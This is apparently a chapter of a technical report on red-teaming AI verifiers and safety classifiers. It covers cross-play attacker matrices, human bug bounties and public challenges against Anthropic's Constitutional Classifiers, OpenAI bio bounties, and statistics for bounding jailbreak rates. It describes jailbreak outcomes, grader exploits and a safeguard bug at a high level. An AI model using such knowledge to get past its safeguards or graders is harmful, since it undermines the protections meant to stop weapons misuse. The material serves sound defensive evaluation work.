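Even a complete matrix can't show whether a verifier has learned more than the attacks in it. In the first section's invented example, the in-loop adversary's success fell in the same way for three different reasons. The table adds the results a tester would see in other pairings, including those with an outside attacker that submits only misreadings. All numbers are acceptances per 1,000 attempts.

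| What happened | First attacker, final verifier | Final attacker, first verifier | Outside attacker, final verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier learned to check the reasoning | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| The verifier learned to spot unit slips | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| The adversary drifted into gibberish | 400 | 50 | 400 |

The middle two columns come from the matrix and identify the failing adversary. Only the outside attacker can separate the other two explanations.

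A fixed panel is a set of outside attackers that the tester runs against every version of the verifier. The idea is old. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes an experiment with evolving poker players in which the researchers added fixed, hand-written strategies. Because the panel never changes, its results are comparable across rounds. No version of the verifier should train on the panel.

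The panel's main weakness is that it doesn't adapt. Once every member fails, the panel can't detect further improvement or show what weaknesses a new attacker would find. Its members may also be too specialised. The gift attacker, which had beaten the December 2023 Go network, won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even at 4 visits. A panel containing only this attacker would have made the undefended network look perfectly robust.

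Choosing strong general models for the panel doesn't solve this. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unbeatable player of Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, against a highly exploitable agent. The strong player won only about 30% of what an opponent tailored to that agent could have won. In Liar's Dice, the equivalent figure was 87%. A nearly unbeatable strategy limits its own losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random can't lose on average but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

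The tester can also train a fresh adversary against each version of the verifier at an equal budget, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky-only provers. This adversary can adapt to the verifier, and because it carries nothing over from earlier rounds, training against earlier verifiers can't have weakened it.

But an equal budget doesn't guarantee an equal shortfall. Against a later verifier, the attacker may get no feedback at all, as apparently happened in chess. Timbers and colleagues also attacked a Go agent and found an effective exploit however much search it used, but finding one took much longer when it searched more. With a short fixed budget, they could have mistaken this delay for robustness. (The exploit relied on how the program scored dead stones at the end of the game, and human players would have counted those games as wins for the agent.)

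To detect a growing shortfall, the tester should run the positive control in every round and continue at least one run well beyond the shared budget. Training new attackers with several seeds takes much more compute than running a panel, so it may be practical only in selected rounds.

The two methods are most informative when they disagree. If the panel's success rate falls but the newly trained attacker's doesn't, the verifier has probably learned to stop mainly attacks like those in the panel. If the new attacker's success rate falls but the panel's stays level when it could have fallen further, the tester should suspect that the attacker was poorly trained before concluding that the verifier is stronger.

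### What published experiments compare

Experiments on hardening differ in which of these comparisons they report:

| Experiment | Comparison across rounds |
|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | Each round's attacker against the same round's verifier |
| Kirchner and colleagues, choosing the best of many solutions | Each verifier on solutions from its own round's helpful prover |
| Kirchner and colleagues, sneaky-only provers | Attackers trained anew against each verifier |
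| Zhong and colleagues | The same stored attacks against several versions of the verifier |
| Zeng and colleagues | The same outside models against several versions of the verifier |
| Tseng and colleagues | Every attacker against every defender, plus outside attackers |

The first two comparisons use only the diagonal. These experiments are too few to show how common this is in papers on self-play red-teaming (training an attacker and a defender against each other) or on joint training of generators and verifiers, but they do show that a full matrix is feasible even for a large experiment.

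Some newer loops also train against old opponents. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models write programs that try to crash one another in the game Core War, and each round trains against a growing history of opponents. This encourages strategies that work against many kinds of opponent. But if developers harden a verifier this way, the entries below the diagonal mostly measure its performance on its own training data, so an outside panel becomes more important.

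Filling in the missing entries takes little work for a short experiment. Kim and Lee compared two rounds, so with saved models they would need only two more measurements: the first attacker against the second verifier, and the second attacker against the first verifier.

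## Human red teams and bug bounties against safety classifiers

Most of the outside attackers described so far have been models or search procedures, but people are also useful, especially for testing a safety classifier trained on machine-written attacks, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. A person can study how the system works, see which attempts it blocks, and try something the training attacks didn't cover.

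People also attack the parts of the system around the classifier. In the first bounty on Anthropic's classifiers, one report seemed to defeat the safeguards completely. The cause was a programming error that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

Human attackers stop being a held-out adversary once developers train on their attacks. For one automated test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers, none of whom had contributed to the classifier's training data. Holding out all of a person's attacks is stricter than holding out only some of them, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

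### How a bounty works

A red team is a group that attacks a system to test it. In a bug bounty, developers pay outsiders for the flaws they report. In bounties on safety classifiers, participants receive a list of forbidden questions and try to get the chatbot that the classifiers guard to answer them.

The main target is a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a prompting strategy that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and gets detailed harmful information. They chose this target because a non-expert attempting a complex process needs help with many steps and can't tell whether an answer is correct. If such a person had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they would get all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. The steps may not be independent in practice, since an attack that works on one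 question may work on similar ones.

The choice of questions affects a bounty's result. In the first bounty, only four reports drew a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 did so for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

To grade the answers, they collected replies from a model without safety training and had a language model turn the main points into a marking scheme. A second model counted how many of those points each answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for replies from the model without safety training. This grading was easier to exploit than the classifiers. Many high-scoring answers were long and contained the expected terms but would have been much less useful than a reply from that model.

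Graders also make the opposite mistake. In a later public challenge, the grading model refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of them. Even a detailed answer may be wrong, because an attack can make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to a science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

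Pay affects which attacks people look for. The first bounty paid $95,000 in total, with up to $15,000 per report depending on how many questions it answered. An answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail of the unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to improve it further. Anthropic later added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail, raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for narrower ones.

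The results also depend on what participants have access to. In the first bounty, they had a description of the system's design and, for most of the programme, could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. Real attackers would rarely get such reliable feedback, because they would have to try the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

### Three tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers

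The first bounty tested a prototype over two months. Anthropic invited 405 people from about 800 applicants, using a language model to score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of those queries.

The figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues divided time into blocks and counted those in which a participant sent a query, choosing a block length to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. If participants overstated their hours, the estimate is too high.

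Participants submitted 113 reports, and 85 remained after the team removed duplicates and reports outside the rules. None of these answered all ten questions with half the detail the unguarded model gave, though nine answered more than six. When the team required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

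But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so this result shows only that a classifier too strict to be practical can withstand many human attackers.

The second test used new classifiers, which Anthropic trained to block information about chemical weapons while refusing far fewer harmless requests. They cut the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Some of these attacks combined techniques in ways that the team had kept out of training. But the team set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false rejections. The paper's description suggests that the final result used the same dataset, in which case the attacks were not fully held out.

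The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals is also uncertain. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant.

The third test was a public challenge in February 2025, which ran for seven days with unchanged classifiers. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, because the method required feeding in parts of an answer and had to be changed for some questions. The other two passed without a universal method.

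Anthropic's headline figure of 339 participants includes only those who passed at least one level. Together they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. In total, 13,960 people tried it and spent more than 10,000 hours on it between them.

| | Prototype bounty | Synthetic test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
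| Attackers | 183 active participants | Generated prompts | 339 participants who passed a level |
| What counted as success | One strategy that answers all ten questions at half the unguarded model's detail | One prompt that gets a harmful answer covering at least a quarter of the expected topics | One strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight questions |
| Cost in refusals | About 44% of traffic refused | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Not reported |
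| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attempts succeeded | One universal jailbreak |

The three results don't form a trend. Weaker classifiers could explain the change from no universal jailbreaks to one, but so could different questions, more participants, or the automatic grader that gave people quick feedback in the public challenge. The 4.4% is a share of individual attempts, so it doesn't measure whether one strategy works on every question. Anthropic also doesn't say in its announcement whether the public challenge used exactly the same classifiers as the synthetic test.

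In its 2026 summary of this work, Anthropic says that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. This appears to mean the public challenge, since the prototype's bug bounty found none.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a tenth of the prompts from the prototype bounty on several versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 14% for a chatbot with ordinary safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. However, the rate was only about 16% for a chatbot with no safety training, so most of these prompts couldn't be used to tell a good classifier from a bad one. The team thinks the rate was this low because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the safeguards.

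### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported human tests of four systems. The first was their version of the older design, with separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. The second used one "exchange" classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. In the third, a small exchange classifier screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a larger exchange classifier. The fourth, built for everyday use, replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the chatbot's internal activity that takes almost no extra compute.

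Each campaign used eight questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Reported discovery time | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | Mean of 27 hours for the four that answered all eight questions | 0.073% |
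| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | Mean of 33 hours | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 hours | 0.050% |

The production system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. The weaker claim for the two-stage system is that no single attack in the bounty got it to answer all eight in detail similar to an unguarded model's.

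The production system has the lowest discovery rate, but the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. At the two-stage system's rate, that chance would be about 48%. The results give some evidence that the production system is harder to break than the older design, but almost none that it is harder to break than the two-stage system.

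The discovery times are harder to compare. Cunningham and colleagues report that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, at 30 hours, so the exchange classifier's second vulnerability must have taken less. But the minimum usually falls as people find more vulnerabilities, because each one is another chance of a short time. Participants found only one in the production system, so its minimum is also its mean and maximum. The times are also participants' own estimates of how long they spent developing an attack, not the total effort by everyone before the first break.

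The rules also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking schemes, and stopped deducting queries from a limited credit. The practice material probably made attackers more efficient. Removing the credit limit could have lowered the discovery rate if people sent more queries per idea. The lower rewards for narrow attacks may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that got answers to only six or seven questions, which would still have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities. The guarded chatbot changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, though the team expects this to matter less than the classifiers.

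The production system's 0.05% refusal rate is far below the prototype's 44%, so its result is much more informative about a usable safeguard. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the earlier figure of 0.38%. The drop is 32% when measured against the 0.073% in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

### Later bounties

Anthropic and OpenAI have since run several more bounties, and their top rewards have risen. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that programme ended in May 2025, participants moved to a new one on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000, uses questions about biological threats, and gives accepted participants free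 access to a model with the current classifiers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions from a new chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but reduced the number of questions to five. One prompt that works on five questions is easier to find than one that works on ten of similar difficulty, so an unclaimed prize in the second programme would be a stronger result for the safeguards, other things being equal. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this programme into an ongoing private one, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

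That announcement omits the number of participants, the hours they spent, and whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. Anthropic's current terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without permission, even after the company has fixed them. This secrecy keeps successful attacks from spreading, but outsiders must rely on the developer for the results. Classifiers may change during an ongoing programme, so the developer should report hours of testing and successful jailbreaks separately for each version.

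### What 3,000 hours without a break can show

The prototype's result puts an upper limit on how often people find universal jailbreaks, if we assume that every hour of effort is equally likely to produce one. Let r be the average number found per hour. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then

> P(none) = e^(−3,000 × r)

This falls to 5% when r = ln(20) / 3,000, or about 0.001. So, with 95% confidence, the rate is at most about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. With the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, the limit is about 0.6 per 1,000 hours.

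The prototype's upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks is fairly loose. Participants in the public challenge found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, or 0.27 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the prototype would have had about a 44% chance of lasting 3,000 hours without one, so the two results don't show that either system was stronger. The production system went 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, which gives a limit of about 1.7 per 1,000 hours. This is higher than the prototype's limit only because people spent less time attacking the production system.

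The assumption of uniform effort is also unrealistic. Suppose that experts contributed 150 of the 3,000 hours and nobody else had any real chance of success. The relevant limit is then one universal jailbreak per 50 expert hours, and a small team of experts could work that many hours in a week. Readers could not tell this from the headline figure of 3,000 hours.

One person's hours also build on each other in a way that different people's hours don't. The prototype's 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each, by the mean estimate, while the universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours to develop. If an attack needs 100 hours of sustained work by one person, a hundred people who spend 30 hours each may never find it, despite spending 3,000 hours in total.

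Pay and motivation can make bounty participants unlike real attackers. The prototype bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour on average, which may not have attracted specialists with better-paid work. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with larger incentives. Someone who intends to misuse the chatbot may work for months without pay, and someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may prefer not to report it. Screening applicants for ethics is sensible when the questions concern weapons, but it also makes participants less like the attackers the classifiers are meant to stop.

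A bounty report should therefore show how the hours were divided among participants, and what experience and earlier successes those participants had. The calculation could then count only the hours of people who had broken a comparable system before. A newcomer might still find the next break, but the resulting limit would be more realistic.

### How long experts take

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests safeguards in cooperation with developers, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report also compares two systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the later system's, about 40 times as long.

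The increase is real progress, but the two times partly reflect different kinds of work. The expert took 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known vulnerability in the earlier system, whereas the 7 hours spent on the later one included inventing a new attack.

Protection is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. In a separate competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

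The Decoder's more recent *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the safeguards before the update.

These times don't contradict the limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, because they concern different systems and much more experienced attackers. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours for a similar attack. But its figures show why developers shouldn't treat total hours as the main measure of a human test, since a highly experienced attacker can find more in 7 hours than a mixed group finds in thousands.

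### People and automated attackers on the same defence

Participants in the bug bounty for the two-stage system in the Constitutional Classifiers++ study found no universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty alone therefore made the system look more robust than it was. We can't tell how much the automation contributed, because the experts differed from the bounty's participants in skill, time and tools.

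A rough comparison from the 2025 classifiers points in the other direction. In the synthetic test, no single prompt transformation got the model to answer all ten questions, whereas people found a universal jailbreak within a week in the public challenge. But the two tests used different questions, and the synthetic attacks were a fixed set that couldn't adapt to the classifiers. People may have succeeded because they could adapt. Automated attackers can also do this if they are newly trained or use search.

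Automated attackers have also improved. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The two kinds of attacker also overlap, because some participants in the prototype bounty used language models to develop their attacks. Their queries were still mostly manual. When Sharma and colleagues excluded queries sent faster than a person could plausibly type them, their estimate of total effort changed by less than 150 hours.

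A fair comparison would give both kinds of attacker the same frozen classifier, questions, grader and feedback. The budget should be set in money, because there is no natural way to convert an hour of a person's time into compute. The tester should also include a third group, people with automated tools, since a capable attacker would probably combine manual and automated methods. The results should list which questions each group broke as well as how many. Suppose people break three questions out of eight and an automated search breaks four, with only one in common. The classifier failed on six questions in total, of which people missed three and the search missed two.

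## Sample sizes, uncertainty and reuse of the test

Failed attacks can put an upper limit on how often attacks succeed, but they can't prove that a verifier is sound. That limit depends on the number of independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of attacks.

### What zero successes prove

If every attack has the same chance p of success and the attacks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would find at least one break. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the limit:

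> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 0 successes in 300 attacks, 0.05^(1/300) is 0.990, so the limit is about 1%. With 0 of 6 attack families broken, 0.05^(1/6) is 0.607, so the limit is about 39% of families. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

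The formula also gives the number of attacks to plan. An upper limit of 1% on the success rate requires 299 attacks with no successes, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. To show that fewer than 10% of attack families would break the verifier, the tester would need 29 families, all of which fail. Even the ASVspoof 5 speech contest had only 16 new attacks.

The 39% applies only if the six families are a random sample of the families that matter, which is rarely true. Testers choose families they know about and can label, while a real attacker may look for one that nobody has listed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another, unless a further assumption links the two. In the Go experiments, for example, the gift attacker won 0 of 200 games against KataGo's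 May 2024 network, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on its win rate, yet another attacker from Tseng and colleagues won 56% of its games.

The value of a clean result also depends on the attack used. Kaur's analysis concerns AI models but applies equally to verifiers. If an attack campaign breaks 90% of weak verifiers and 10% of acceptable ones, it fails nine times as often against an acceptable verifier as against a weak one, so a failed attack is good evidence that the verifier is acceptable. If it instead breaks 85% of acceptable verifiers, the ratio is only 1.5. The tester can use the positive control to estimate how often the attack beats a weak verifier. The rate against acceptable verifiers is harder to estimate, because the tester would need some that are already known to be acceptable.

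When some attacks succeed, an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of plausible success rates. In the invented log for the proof grader, the attacker succeeded on 22 of 500 problems. The 95% interval is 2.8% to 6.6%, so the excess over the claimed 2% is unlikely to be due to chance. The usual shortcut, taking the standard error as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, works badly for small samples and rare events. With zero successes, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

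### How clustering shrinks a sample

Attacks from one family often succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than an independent attack would. The within-family correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if the attacks are independent and 1 if all attacks in a family have the same result. With n attacks in families of m,

> effective number of attacks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 300 attacks in 6 families of 50 with ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 300 attacks count as about 12 independent ones. Increasing each family to 5,000 attacks would leave the effective number at about 12, because it cannot exceed the number of families divided by ρ. Adding a seventh family of 50 would raise the effective number to nearly 14.

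Kaur warns against putting this effective number into the exact formula for the upper limit, because it comes from an approximation for variances. Doing so here would give a limit of about 22%. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between families, gives about 11%. The same model gives 1% if the correlation ρ is 0 and 39% if ρ is 1. If all 300 attacks fail, the results contain no information about ρ, so the tester has to estimate it from other data, for example by running the same attacks on a weaker verifier.

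Clustering also matters in ordinary evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions.

### Attempts and tasks

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Success rates of 1% per attempt and 63% per task can therefore describe the same verifier.

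Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of jailbreaks in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the second method got one reply per request. The researchers also sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. Many specialised jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this chatbot in an earlier study, though with a different judge. Testers should therefore check whether an elaborate attack beats repeating the plain request for the same number of tries.

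Verifiers with the same per-attempt rate can have different per-task rates. Suppose verifiers A and B both accept 1% of attempts. A has a 1% chance of accepting each attempt on every task, so 100 attempts per task break about 63% of tasks. B accepts every attempt on 1% of tasks and none on the others, so 100 attempts per task break only 1%. Results from Zeng and colleagues on 155 hardened SETA tasks fall between these extremes. With three attempts per task and no hints, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 35.1% of attempts and on 50.3% of tasks. If all the tasks had been equally easy to cheat on, it would have succeeded on about 73%.

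Repeated attempts on one task are therefore a cluster too. Miller advises averaging the results for each task and calculating the uncertainty from those averages. Extra attempts have limited value, and adding tasks would help more. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, six answers per question reduce the variance by five-ninths, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by only two-thirds.

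Comparing two versions of a verifier takes much more data than setting a limit for one. By Kaur's calculation, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,679 attacks on each version. Running the same attacks on both and analysing the difference for each attack can reduce this number. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, apparently through an arithmetic error.)

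No sample size corrects for a biased judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it counts more failed attacks as successes on one system and misses more successes on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%, respectively.

### Attackers, seeds and repeated training

An average success rate over attackers can hide one attacker that often succeeds. If nine attackers never succeed and a tenth succeeds in 60% of attempts, the average is 6%. With 1,000 attempts per attacker, that average has narrow error bars but is far from every attacker's actual rate, and anyone who wants to fool the verifier will copy the tenth. The tester should report each attacker's rate and base the conclusion on the highest, measured on the sealed problems.

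When an attacker is trained, each training run counts as one independent trial. Kaur likewise counts a hundred probes by a human expert as one trial if each probe is based on the last. If an attacker submits 10,000 wrong proofs and the verifier rejects them all, the tester learns a lot about that attacker but little about what another run might find. If three runs with different seeds all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs that would find a break is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Ten failed runs lower it to 26%. Runs with the same starting model and reward may also all fail for the same reason, so the tester usually learns more from varying the starting point than from adding another seed.

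Rerunning an attack with different random seeds tests only one verifier. To show that a hardening method works in general, developers have to repeat the hardening with different seeds and attack every resulting verifier. If three hardening runs produce verifiers with false acceptance rates of 3%, 4% and 25%, the method is unreliable, even if one of the verifiers is good enough to deploy.

### How a held-out set wears out

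A held-out set becomes less reliable as a test of unseen attacks when developers train on its attacks or use it to choose among versions. Publishing the attacks can have the same effect, because they may end up in a later verifier's training data without its developers noticing.

Picking the version of a verifier that scores best on a test set can make its error rate look much lower than it is, even when nobody trains on the set. Suppose 20 versions all have an underlying false acceptance rate of 5%, and their errors are unrelated. On 200 held-out attacks, the best version will typically accept about 5, or 2.5%. A developer who reports that score is reporting about half the underlying rate.

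Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used data with random labels to demonstrate the problem, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. They used a held-out set of 10,000 examples to check which of 10,000 features seemed to predict the label, built a classifier from 500 of them, and tested it on the same held-out set. Its measured accuracy was over 63%.

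Their remedy, called Thresholdout, limits what each query reveals. It compares a result on the developers' own data with the result on the held-out set. If the two are close, the developers receive only a confirmation. Otherwise, they receive an estimate with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. In the experiment, this prevented the false result. The method can answer very many queries, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of failed checks it can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. The guarantee also assumes independent examples, so it doesn't directly apply to 300 attacks from six families.

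A simpler method from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers. Suppose developers may ask up to nine times whether a version does clearly worse on the sealed attacks than on their own, and the holder stops answering after the first "yes". The answers are then either all "no" or end with a "yes" at one of nine points, which makes ten possible sequences. The answers can therefore lead to at most ten different final versions. If the sealed set has a 0.1% chance of giving a seriously misleading score for any one version, the chance for the final version is at most 1%. If the holder kept answering after a "yes", there would be 512 possible sequences and the bound would rise to 51%.

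The holder can also divide the sealed material into reserves and open one for each release, but this uses up families quickly. Six families would last three releases at two per release, and even if a verifier withstands both families, the upper limit on the share of families that could defeat it is still 78%. Training a new attacker for each release avoids part of this problem, because its attacks don't exist until the verifier is frozen. But the training recipe can also become less useful as a test if developers use the same reward and starting model in their own hardening loop.

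### From results to diagnoses

The table gives the most likely diagnosis for common patterns of results. A real test may show several of them at once.

| Pattern of results | Most likely diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks fail, but fresh ones succeed at low cost | Patched exploits | Harden against more varied attacks, then train another fresh adversary |
| Fresh attacks fail, and so does the positive control | No conclusion | Fix the attack and repeat the test |
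| Fresh attacks fail, the positive control succeeds, and false rejections are stable | Evidence of robustness within the stated threat model and budget | Try larger budgets, stronger models and people |
| All attacks fail, but false rejections have risen | A stricter verifier that may be no better at telling right from wrong | Compare versions at the same false rejection rate |
| Errors from trained families fail, but a held-out family succeeds as often as before hardening | Little protection carries over to that family | Report each family separately and hold out others |
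| The loop's success rate falls, and its latest attacker also does worse than earlier ones against old verifiers | A weaker attacker | Use outside attackers and newly trained ones |
| Few attacks succeed, but the rate is still rising when the budget runs out | Too little training to judge | Continue the run and report attack cost |
| One seed succeeds and the others fail | A real flaw that this attack finds only sometimes | Confirm the break and run more seeds |
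| Attacks fail without the verifier's code but succeed with it | Remaining flaws that are hard to find from outside | Report both rates and retest with stronger attackers |
| The verifier rejects wrong work in the attacker's style but accepts the same errors after rewriting | A learned tell | Retrain with right and wrong work in the same styles |
| Scores on the held-out set improve with each release, but a new set shows no gain | A worn-out test set | Retire the set and open a sealed reserve |
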